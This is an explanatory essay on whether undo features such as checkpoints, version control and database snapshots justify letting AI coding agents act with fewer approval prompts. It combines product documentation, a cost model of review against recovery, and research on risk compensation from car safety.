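# Rollback as a reason to give AI agents broader permissions

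## What does it mean to undo an agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to edit files, run commands, change databases and call online services, often taking many such actions in one task. Several companies that make agents also provide ways to undo an agent's actions. The general term is rollback, which means returning files, a database or another system to an earlier recorded state. Makers and users often cite rollback as a reason to let an agent do more before a person checks its work.

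Rollback makes mistakes less damaging, but it may also make people less careful to avoid them, an effect that psychologists and economists call risk compensation. Which effect is larger depends first on what an undo feature restores, which varies greatly by type of action.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, a developer lists the tools it can use and the inputs each one takes. According to *How tool use works* by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces either another request or a final answer. The developer's own software runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search.

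Some tool requests only read something, such as a file. Others have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the conversation. Anthropic's examples are sending an email, writing a file and updating a record. A model's request has no effect until the software runs the tool, so the software can stop and consult a person first.

### Who gives permission

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action it proposes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four answers. According to Anthropic, the user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, say yes and hand the reviewing to a second model, or say no. The second and third answers also reduce the number of later prompts.

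Auto-approve settings do the same thing in advance, by letting chosen kinds of action run without a prompt. Users of Claude Code can write rules that allow an action, require approval for it, or forbid it, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it. The program running the model enforces these rules. An instruction to the model, such as "never delete anything", influences what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

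Most people choose among preset permission levels instead of writing rules. The levels have different names but are fairly similar across Claude Code, Copilot in VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Mistral's Vibe.

| Product | Asks before most risky actions | Lets file edits through | A second model reviews | Skips prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | acceptEdits | auto | bypassPermissions |
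| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | no separate level | Assisted permissions | Allow all |
| Codex | untrusted | on-request, inside the workspace | Auto-Review | never |
| Vibe | ask | accept-edits | smart-approve | auto-approve |

Coding agents differ more in their default permission settings than in the settings they offer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's actions before they run, instead of the user. Anthropic adds that this does not guarantee safety. New VS Code sessions start at the manual level, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, while Vibe's default approves file edits automatically but requires the user's approval for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating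 system). A setting that approves file edits may also approve other changes, as Claude Code's acceptEdits mode does for commands that move or delete files within the working folder.

Approval is distinct from sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to certain folders and network addresses. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets technical boundaries, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing them. A sandbox limits how far a mistake can spread but does not reverse a mistake made inside the boundary.

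The user picks a permission level and answers the prompts. Often there is also an operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, which can set limits that the user cannot lift. Administrators can disable the auto and bypass modes of Claude Code, for instance, and VS Code shows levels that the organisation has blocked but does not let anyone select them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, in which Codex must work inside a sandbox and get approval before it contacts unfamiliar internet domains. The operator often controls the database and its backups too, so a user may be able to approve a deletion that they cannot reverse.

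### One mistake, four means of recovery

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks an agent to retire a product line. The agent edits the price file, deletes the database table of the line's orders, and emails a customer that the shop has cancelled her order. An hour later, the developer learns that the shop is keeping the line. Pressing the stop button won't undo any of this, because stopping a request leaves every completed edit, command and other action in place, according to Microsoft's *Work with chat messages and responses*.

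Programmers have long used version control, which keeps a history of a project's files, to undo changes. In Git, the most common version control program, a developer commits files to record their state and can later return to that state. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, committed work can almost always be recovered, even from a deleted branch, but lost work that was never committed is probably gone for good. Git can therefore restore the price file to its last committed version, but if the developer had spent the morning improving that file without committing, those improvements would be lost too. Git has no copy of the orders, which are stored in the running database, outside the project's files.

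A session checkpoint covers some of that gap. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user message, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code should return the price file to its state just before the request, including the morning's work. But the checkpoint holds only changes that the agent made with its file-editing tools, so restoring it won't recover the dropped table or recall the email. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

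Restoring an agent's conversation to an earlier point can give the false impression that its actions have been undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from its world state, meaning the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always return the epistemic state to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world state. If an agent emails a customer and is then rewound, its context no longer includes sending the email, but the customer still has it.

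Researchers also use the word "rollback" in ways that blur this difference. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds the word used for three operations: reverting a fact stored inside the agent, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any of the three, and undoing outside effects is the rarest. The count covers research works, not commercial products, many of which do have checkpoints.

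To restore the table, the developer needs a record of the database itself. A snapshot is a copy of the database's state at one moment. Many databases also keep a running log. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes one that records every change to the data files, mainly so that the database can be repaired after a crash. An administrator can start from an older copy, replay the logged changes, and stop at a chosen moment, such as just before a table was dropped. Hagander notes in *Locating the recovery point just before a dropped table* that PostgreSQL can stop at an exact millisecond or transaction, but somebody has to find out which one.

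Some hosting services make this easier with branches. Neon's *Branching* describes a branch as an isolated clone that shares its parent's data and stores only the later differences. If the developer had pointed the agent at a branch, the agent would have dropped the clone's table and left the shop's orders alone. Without a branch, the developer can still return the database to an earlier moment within the restore window, which was one day by default in July 2025. But returning the whole database to an hour ago would also erase the past hour's orders for every other product. It is safer to create a new branch from the earlier moment and copy only the dropped table back.

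Databases also have a ROLLBACK command, but it cancels only changes that the database has not yet made final. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that agents use to update a small SQLite database. They found that the tool made each change final before returning a result, so when they issued ROLLBACK afterwards, there was nothing left to cancel.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *backup* as a "copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary". The definition doesn't mention separation from the live system, which matters most when the threat is a program with wide access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many cases in which ransomware, software that encrypts data for extortion, also encrypted the backups on connected drives. In *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post for the NCSC, James L therefore asks organisations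 to keep at least one backup offline at any time and to test regularly that their backups work. This is in addition to the older rule of keeping three copies on two devices, with one off site. The NCSC's later *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests blocking any request to delete or alter an existing backup. An agent whose credentials reach the backups could destroy them just as ransomware can. If the shop made a separate backup last night, it can restore the table, but without today's orders. None of the four methods can remove the email from the customer's inbox.

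### Restoration, compensation and neither

The shop can follow up the email with another one. This is compensation, a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. Designers of business software relied on it long before AI agents existed. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work on connecting business systems, describes nearly the same case, a letter mailed to a customer and then a phone call asking the customer to ignore it. Its other example is a mistaken bank transfer. Reversing the transfer restores the balance, but the record now shows two transfers instead of none. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* likewise warns that compensation may not return the data to its original state. The business has to judge whether the result is good enough.

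Zhai and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. Let exec(a) stand for the effect of an action a on the world. The action is reversible if there is an inverse action a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id,

where id means no change at all, so that doing a and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leads to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data that nobody backed up. A remaining class takes in actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

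If the user changes the instructions halfway through a task, the agent can abandon earlier steps that changed nothing, and undoing reversible steps takes only the work of running their inverses. A conflicting compensable step causes some loss that no planning can avoid, and after a conflicting irreversible step the agent can no longer satisfy the new instructions in full. The proof only unpacks the definitions. In practice, different tools can help, as can leaving irreversible steps until last, but a more capable model does not help once the email has been sent.

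The scheme treats reversibility as a property of the action, but much of it depends on the circumstances. Zhai and colleagues offer creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair. Deleting a newly created file does leave things as they were, but recreating a deleted file works only if somebody kept its contents. Similarly, a shop can undo dropping its orders table only if it has a good snapshot, though the command is the same either way.

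Researchers also disagree about the email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable by a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. Whether a correction is enough depends largely on what the email contained. A customer who reads that her order is cancelled, and ten minutes later that it has been reinstated, has lost little unless she has already bought the item elsewhere. If the agent had pasted another customer's card number into the message, no correction could undo the disclosure. The stricter rule suits software that has to decide before sending and may be unable to judge the content. After the fact, it seems more accurate to call the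 cancellation notice compensable and the leaked number irreversible.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They set three requirements for exact restoration.

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
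2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The price file can meet all three conditions. Git or a checkpoint holds the old version, the developer can write to the file, and nobody outside has looked at it. But the third condition can easily fail. If the shop's website loaded the new prices during that hour and a customer ordered at one of them, the developer can still restore the file, but the customer still has a claim to the wrong price.

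For the dropped table, the second condition is the most likely to fail. Permission to drop a table is separate from permission to restore a database, and an agent may well have only the first. If the developer has to call an administrator, Waghmare and Sufi would class the action as "hard to recover", however good the snapshot is. Outsiders may also have acted before the table was restored. For example, a warehouse that checked the order list during that time may have failed to send a parcel.

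The email passes the first test because the shop's "sent" folder holds a full record of what went out. But that record alone doesn't let the shop undo the email, because the customer has already received it and the shop cannot change her inbox or her memory.

A restore that meets all three conditions can still do harm, because the conditions cover only the old state and not work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files in which an agent made one edit and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's change in all four files. A procedure that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but where both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve. The researchers built these cases to probe for failure, so the results don't show how often it happens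 in ordinary use. They do show that a perfect match with the starting state is a poor test of success. In a companion experiment, dropping a database table that the agent had created restored the database's exact original state but destroyed a row added in the meantime.

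## Why is rollback offered as a reason to review agents less?

Companies that make coding agents argue that users who can undo an agent's work can check less of it in advance. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, alongside the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told users they could pursue "more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they could always return to an earlier state of the code. The announcement also stated the limits on what checkpoints cover.

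The most explicit statement is in Cline's *Checkpoints*, part of the manual for a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. Checkpoints "make auto-approve practical", according to Cline, because without them the agent could make many changes before the user noticed a problem. With them, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". Cline recommends the following workflow:

1. Turn on auto-approve for file edits and commands.
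2. Let the agent work through the task.
3. Review the final result.
4. If something is wrong, restore the last good checkpoint.
5. Give the agent more specific guidance.

For risky changes in particular, Cline advises letting the agent proceed and restoring if the change fails. Cline was still publishing this advice in late November 2026.

In this workflow, the user reviews the work once, after the whole task, instead of before each action. The workflow also auto-approves some actions that a checkpoint can't undo. Cline's checkpoints are snapshots of the project's files, saved after every edit and command, so the user can reverse a command's damage to those files but not its changes to a database on another machine.

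Amazon makes a similar case for its coding tool, Kiro. In *Never lose your way* (November 2025), Vogel and Kiuna wrote that checkpoints give developers the confidence to let Kiro "take bigger swings", and let them think about what they want to build "instead of carefully controlling every step". Vogel and Kiuna also warned that restoring a checkpoint resets every file Kiro touched, so the developer loses any later edits to those files. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same kind of loss in their tests.

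Other makers promise safety without mentioning review. Replit opens *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* by telling users that "you never have to worry about losing your work", and its checkpoints do include connected databases. Neon, whose database branches support that feature, invites people to code with Replit's agent "without fear". According to *Checkpointing*, the checkpoints in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, let users "safely experiment with and apply code changes". Gemini CLI creates a checkpoint when the user approves a tool that changes files, so its checkpoints accompany approval instead of replacing it.

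Cursor made a more modest claim in 2025, telling users that checkpoints let them undo the agent's changes "if needed" and that "checkpoints are not version control". More autonomous agents do not always offer more ways to undo changes. According to a reply in the 2026 forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's cloud and background agents, which work with less supervision, have no restore button.

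### The case for recovering instead of preventing

There is a good argument behind the marketing. Review takes a person's attention, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. Vogel and Kiuna point out that a developer may spend more time reviewing each change than writing the code would take. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the programming-tool maker JetBrains in which teams describe pressure on reviews. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Harvey, who leads the research group DORA, also treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders must get past.

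Reviewers also spend most of their effort on harmless actions. If one action in a hundred is harmful, someone who reviews all of them reads 99 harmless ones to find it. Recovery takes effort only when there is damage to repair. It can also be based on better information. A reviewer has to predict from a proposed change whether the program will still work, while someone who lets the change through can run the tests and find out. Vogel and Kiuna give the example of a developer who can't decide between two designs for a programming interface. The developer can have the agent build one, try it out, rewind and have it build the other, and will learn more this way than from any advance review.

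Some companies have responded to the larger volume of changes by improving detection and recovery. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the number of code changes Spotify accepts each month more than doubled with AI. Spotify then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. Better detection makes rollback more useful, since a company has to notice that a release is bad before it can roll it back.

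### What software-delivery research measured

The argument is older than AI agents. DORA, now part of Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how their teams release changes and how often those changes fail. Many companies require a manager or a change advisory board outside the team to approve each release. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim examined whether this helped, using survey data that Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* dates to 2014–2017. Organisations that required outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to restore service. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The book concluded that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

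DORA's 2019 research also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers an explanation that the data supported: slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which puts more at risk. DORA also advises against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less attention for the changes that need it. This advice applies well to an agent that asks for approval of every command.

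The finding about approval boards applies less well to agents. A board may meet days after a change was written, and its members may know little about it, whereas a developer who answers an approval prompt is in the middle of the task and can reply in seconds. DORA's alternative to the board also includes review. A colleague checks each change during development, automated tests and monitoring catch further problems, and risky changes get extra scrutiny. The research is therefore evidence against approval by people removed from the work, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer should stop checking an agent's commands.

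More recent evidence on recovery comes from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July of that year. It asked how long they generally took to restore service after a change caused an outage or degraded service. About 21% said less than an hour, and 56.5% in all said less than a day. About 15% needed more than a week. For many teams, recovery is quick enough to be a realistic alternative to some prevention. But these answers don't show how often attempts to restore service fail.

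The same survey is the closest thing to direct evidence on rollback and AI. Respondents rated their own teams' effectiveness and collaboration. More AI use went with a medium-sized improvement in team performance among people who used rollback most, but DORA found no substantiated link among those who rarely used it. DORA calls version control a "psychological safety net" that lets teams experiment because they can easily return to a stable state. The survey result supports the makers' claim that undo helps people get more out of AI.

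DORA's findings don't show that rollback makes AI-assisted work safer. More AI use was associated with less stable delivery, meaning more releases that needed urgent repair and more unplanned fixes. DORA states that reliance on rollback "does not directly reduce instability". It suspects that rollback helps because AI produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review and more likely to need undoing.

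DORA can't be sure what causes what, so it describes its results as comparisons between people. Teams that often use rollback may have better tools and habits overall. The survey also describes an earlier way of working, mostly with chatbots and code completion. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never used AI in "agent mode", in which it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight, and agents are much more capable now.

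If large batches are harder to review, Cline's third step is harder than it sounds, because a user who lets the agent finish the whole task has to look for mistakes in all of its changes at once. DORA's *Version control* suggests a middle course of committing small changes often, each time the code is in a clean state, so that the developer has smaller pieces to review and more exact points to return to. DORA still values review in its later work. According to Pope's summary of a May 2026 DORA report, in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), organisations without strong reviews, mature platforms and clear workflows "amplify chaos" when they adopt AI.

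### When does review pay for itself?

A simple model of expected cost can make the disagreement more precise. Let

- p be the chance that an action is harmful,
- q be the share of harmful actions that review catches and stops,
- k be the cost of reviewing one action, and
- D be the expected loss from a harmful action that goes ahead.

Without review, each action costs pD on average. With review, it costs k + p(1 − q)D, because the user pays for the review and still suffers the mistakes that it misses. Review is worth its cost when

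p × q × D > k.

Rollback changes only D. If L is the full loss when recovery fails, c is the cost of restoring, and r is the chance that recovery works, then

D = (1 − r)L + rc.

If recovery never works, D equals L. As recovery becomes more reliable, D falls towards c, which is usually much smaller. A smaller D means that review saves less, so at some point it no longer pays. Rearranging the two formulas gives that point:

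r = (L − k/(pq)) / (L − c).

The makers' reasoning is therefore logically valid. Better recovery reduces the value of review, and a user who ignores this will waste time on checks that aren't worth making. But the conclusion depends on the true value of r, and the user has to act on what they believe r to be.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and that each harmful action causes a $10,000 loss unless the user recovers from it. Restoring costs $50. Reviewing each action costs $5 of the reviewer's time, and review catches 80% of harmful actions.

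Without rollback, an unreviewed action costs $100 on average. Review reduces this to $25: $5 for the review and $20 for the mistakes it misses. Rollback changes these figures as follows.

| Chance that recovery works (r) | Average cost without review | Average cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback | $100.00 | $25.00 |
| 0.70 | $30.35 | $11.07 |
| 0.90 | $10.45 | $7.09 |
| 0.94 | $6.47 | $6.29 |
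| 0.99 | $1.50 | $5.30 |

A user who believes that r is 0.99 will drop review and expect to pay about $1.50 an action, which is the best choice if the belief is right. But if r is really 0.70, the user pays about $30. Continuing to review with rollback would have cost about $11, and reviewing everything without rollback would have cost $25, so adding rollback has left the user worse off even though it works most of the time.

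Review stops being worthwhile only when r is above about 0.94, but unreviewed work with rollback beats reviewed work without it once r is above about 0.75. Between those values, a user who drops review is better off than before rollback was available, and so may feel that the decision was right, even though keeping review would be better.

Wrongly stopping review also costs more than needlessly continuing it. A user who stops when r is 0.70 loses about $19 an action, while one who continues when r is 0.99 wastes about $3.80. A user who doesn't know which value is true should therefore be about 84% sure that r is 0.99 before stopping.

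Users are slow to correct this belief through experience. With r at 0.70, only three actions in a thousand are harmful and unrecoverable. A user who lets an agent take 100 unreviewed actions has a 74% chance of avoiding any such loss. Until one happens, rollback will have repaired every mistake the user has seen.

People can also easily overestimate r, because recovery succeeds only if four conditions hold. Somebody has to notice the harm in time, an intact copy has to exist, the copy has to contain what the user lost, and the user needs the authority to restore it. If each condition independently holds 98% of the time, all four hold only about 92% of the time, which is too low to justify dropping review in the example.

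The saved copy may not exist. Tabnine leaves checkpointing off by default in its command-line agent, and warns that the feature "will silently fail" if the user hasn't installed Git. Makers can also encourage overconfidence by stating the promise of rollback more boldly than its limits. IBM tells users of its coding agent, Bob, that they can "always revert to any state", and then explains that rollback doesn't undo changes made outside Bob's tasks.

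### How the answer changes with the numbers

If an action can do at most $500 of damage, reviewing it isn't worthwhile even without rollback, because the review would save $4 on average and cost $5. This is probably true of many edits to ordinary files, and for those the makers' advice to stop checking each one seems right.

At the other extreme, if a harmful action would cost $1 million, r would have to exceed 0.9994 before the user should drop a $5 review. Few users could know that their recovery was that reliable. For very high-stakes actions, then, users can expect an undo feature to reduce their losses, but it is a poor reason to stop reviewing.

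The value of review also depends on how often the agent makes harmful mistakes. If only one action in a thousand is harmful and the loss is again $10,000, review costs more than it saves once r is above about 0.38. When an agent rarely makes mistakes, rollback can therefore be much less effective and still justify skipping review. A low error rate is a separate argument for broader permissions, and it depends on evidence about the agent rather than its checkpoints.

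The same calculation favors keeping cheap automated review, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Suppose a review costs five cents and catches only 40% of harmful actions. At the original 1% rate, it is worth its cost whenever D is above $12.50. D is always higher than that because restoring costs $50, so this review would be worth having even if rollback always worked. The calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions, which could be substantial. Still, it suggests that rollback is a better argument for replacing human review of routine actions than for having no review at all.

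Because L and r differ so much between actions, a user needn't make one decision for the whole agent. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the consultant CJ Combs describes using different protections for different risks. A scheduling agent might arrange a meeting with the wrong person, so Combs added a confirmation step that displays the proposed schedule and the question "Are you sure?" A cleaning company's agent might overwrite a good record, so Combs added a second agent that holds new records in temporary storage, where an employee can undo a mistake.

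### Why recovery may fail when the loss is largest

The model so far uses one value of r for every mistake, but r is likely to be lower for the largest ones. If an agent makes a bad edit to one file, older copies are usually safe somewhere else. If it deletes a whole storage volume or cloud account, it may also destroy the snapshots stored there. Broader permissions can therefore raise L and lower r at the same time, because an agent with enough access to cause a very large loss may also have enough to destroy the means of recovery.

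Large mistakes may also affect systems outside the company, where they are harder to undo. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a data-security company that sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, gave IT Brew the example of bank transfers.

When r falls as L rises, the average success rate of recovery becomes misleading. If r̄ and L̄ are the averages of r and L over all harmful actions, the average unrecovered loss is

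(1 − r̄)L̄ − Cov(r, L),

where Cov(r, L) is the covariance, which is negative when recovery works less often for larger losses. Subtracting a negative number adds to the loss, so a calculation from the averages alone gives too low a figure.

The error can be large. Suppose 90% of harmful actions cost $1,000 each and rollback always recovers from them. The other 10% cost $91,000 each, and rollback recovers from half of them. The average loss is still $10,000, and recovery works 95% of the time overall, which is above the 94% threshold. A user who looked only at these averages would drop review and expect to pay about $5.50 an action. The real cost would be about $46, compared with about $14 if the user kept reviewing. The user would see little sign of this in everyday use, because nine in ten of the agent's mistakes would be small ones that rollback fully repaired.

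## Do people take more risks when mistakes cost less?

Some users decide deliberately how careful to be, by weighing the effort of review against the harm a mistake would do. Most people don't, but they may still relax and let more mistakes through once they believe that mistakes do little harm. Researchers have argued for half a century about how much of a safety measure's benefit is lost because people become less careful, and most of the evidence comes from cars.

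### Safer cars, different driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several car safety features mandatory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared this prediction with the trend in actual deaths and concluded that regulation had not reduced them. He argued that some buyers would have wanted safer cars without the law and that drivers responded to the devices by taking more risks, which together cancelled nearly all of the benefit. The data suggested that more car occupants survived, but that more pedestrians died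 and nonfatal accidents became more common.

Under this explanation, even a sensible driver may go faster. Drivers give up some safety for speed on every trip, and speeding is less dangerous if a crash is less likely to kill. We can predict the direction of the change from this argument, but not its size. Peltzman's longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, finds only that the evidence is broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

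In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), which presents the theory from its supporters' side, compares this accepted level of risk to a thermostat setting. According to the theory, when a road seems safer than drivers require, they speed up or pay less attention, and accidents rise. News of the accidents then makes the road seem more dangerous, and drivers slow down again. Better brakes therefore reduce accidents only temporarily. To reduce them permanently, a government or employer would have to lower the level of risk people accept, for example by rewarding accident-free work.

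The theory's supporters cite Sweden's and Iceland's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend once people found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared.

In Wilde's theory, the risk people take can keep differing from the risk they accept only when they consistently misjudge it. Undo features could lead to such misjudgment, because an agent's user may rarely see a recovery fail, whereas drivers hear about crashes fairly often. Even a user with a fixed target level of risk could therefore spend a long time taking far more risk than they intended.

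### Measuring the offset

The size of the response is easy to define:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in loss ÷ predicted reduction in loss).

The predicted reduction is what the safety measure would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour. An offset of zero means people received the whole predicted benefit, 100% means they received none, and anything above 100% means losses increased. In Peltzman's case, if deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, the devices should have cut deaths by about 17%. Peltzman found no reduction, so the offset was about 100%. Wilde's theory also implies an offset of 100% in the long run for any measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk.

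Suppose an undo feature cuts the loss from each mistake by 90%, but users let through three times as many mistakes. Total losses then fall to 30% of their old level, a reduction of 70% instead of 90%, so the extra mistakes cancel about 22% of the expected reduction. If users let through ten times as many mistakes, total losses return to their old level.

More generally, let s be the share of the loss that undo removes from each mistake, and let m be the number of mistakes that users let through, as a multiple of the old number. Then

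offset = (m − 1)(1 − s) / s,

and the gain disappears when m reaches 1/(1 − s). The table shows what happens when mistakes triple.

| Share of each loss that undo removes | Change in total losses if mistakes triple | Offset | Multiple of mistakes that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | up 50% | 200% | 2 |
| 70% | down 10% | 86% | 3.3 |
| 90% | down 70% | 22% | 10 |
| 99% | down 97% | 2% | 100 |

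Recovery can offset a lot of carelessness only if it is very good. Someone who believes that undo removes 99% of each loss can reasonably tolerate three times as many mistakes. But if undo actually removes only half of each loss, tripling the mistakes makes total losses 50% higher than they were without undo.

The hypothetical user who dropped a $5 review went further. The review had caught 80% of harmful actions, so dropping it let five times as many through. If recovery works 99% of the time, the user's losses from mistakes still fall from $20 to about $1.50 per action, an offset of about 6%. If it works 70% of the time, losses rise to about $30 per action, an offset of 174%.

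An offset can be reasonable. The user with 99% recovery also saves $5 on each skipped review, just as a driver who goes faster gets home sooner. It is a bad trade if the person has misjudged the risk, or if somebody else bears it, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's data.

A similar problem arises when undo covers only some of an agent's actions. Suppose half of the expected losses come from bad edits and half from mistaken emails. A checkpoint removes 90% of the loss from edits and none from emails. If the user becomes less careful about both, and three times as many mistakes of each kind get through, losses from edits fall by 70% but losses from emails triple. The total rises by 65%, even though the checkpoint works as intended.

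### Partial or full offset?

Robertson (1977) disputed Peltzman's conclusion in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, citing studies in which seat belts and the federally required designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Robertson also noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. Controlling for vehicle type and age, it found that cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million miles. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. The study estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in total.

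In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) returned to the kind of time-series data that Peltzman had used. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. They wrote that the key question for policymakers was how much offsetting occurs.

The evidence that people take more risks is stronger in studies that observed actual driving. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that German taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes had as many accidents as other taxi drivers and drove more carelessly. In a study by Janssen, people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster and followed other cars more closely when they had to wear one. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly chosen roads and compared them with 586 km without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there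 was no sign that the accident rate fell. This is a good test because random selection should have made the two sets of roads otherwise alike.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged because riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the offset was small. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023), Pope and Tollison found in 2010 that mandatory head-and-neck restraints had almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while increasing the number of accidents per race. Drivers took more risks, but the restraint was so effective that they were still safer overall, although it did not protect car owners from the damage caused by the extra crashes.

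In the Formula One study, drivers also responded more strongly to changes in the chance that a crash would kill them than to safety changes in general. Rollback is a protection of this kind, since it makes a mistake less harmful without making it less likely. But racing drivers are an unusual group, because they have a lot to gain from speed and long practice in judging danger.

Even good studies of crashes can't show whether people have a target level of risk. Hoyes points out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that accident statistics reveal only the consequences of a safety change, and that researchers have used simulators to examine the rest. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The theory's supporters accept that accidents per kilometre have fallen a great deal, but argue that accidents per head have not, once periods of high unemployment are taken into account. The choice of measure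 also matters for AI agents. If being able to undo an agent's actions leads a developer to delegate five times as much work, losses per task may fall while losses per week rise.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, doubt that the usual methods can answer this question. Drivers in a simulator or on a test track don't face the physical and financial risks that make people weigh speed against safety on real roads. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so researchers can't see the trips on which a safety feature, or a careful driver, prevented one. National totals avoid that bias but answer only a few questions. Stories about agents deleting data have the same gap as police reports, because they leave out the users who relied on undo and lost nothing.

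The evidence on ordinary driving seems to best support a partial offset, in which riskier behaviour cancels some of a safety measure's benefit. The size of the offset is uncertain, and it does seem to be full in some groups. In a 2000 review of the research, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Hedlund similarly concluded that people compensate in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how much effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

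Undo features for agents rate high on all four factors. The restore button is easy to see, makers advertise that mistakes will do almost no harm, users save time as soon as they stop reviewing, and they can turn on auto-approve with one setting. Some risk compensation therefore seems likely. But nearly all the research concerns injury and illness, and people may respond differently when the danger is to a database.

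### What happens when undo costs more

Experiments with computer users are closer to the case of an AI agent. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, assumed that planning takes effort, just as acting does. People should therefore plan their next move only as long as planning saves more effort than it uses. If each move takes more effort, they should plan more and make fewer moves.

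O'Hara and Payne tested this in three experiments. In one, they made the undo command harder to use in the slide-jump puzzle, where the player slides or jumps pieces into an empty space, but left ordinary moves unchanged. In another, they locked the screen for a moment after every move in the eight-puzzle, a three-by-three frame of numbered tiles. People given the harder undo or the delay planned more and solved the puzzles in fewer moves. The third experiment repeated the delay with a task resembling office administration and found the same effects, so they aren't limited to puzzles.

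The slide-jump experiment is the closest to rollback, because only the effort needed to undo a move changed. When undoing was easier, people planned less and made more moves. That was sensible if trying a move took less effort than thinking it through.

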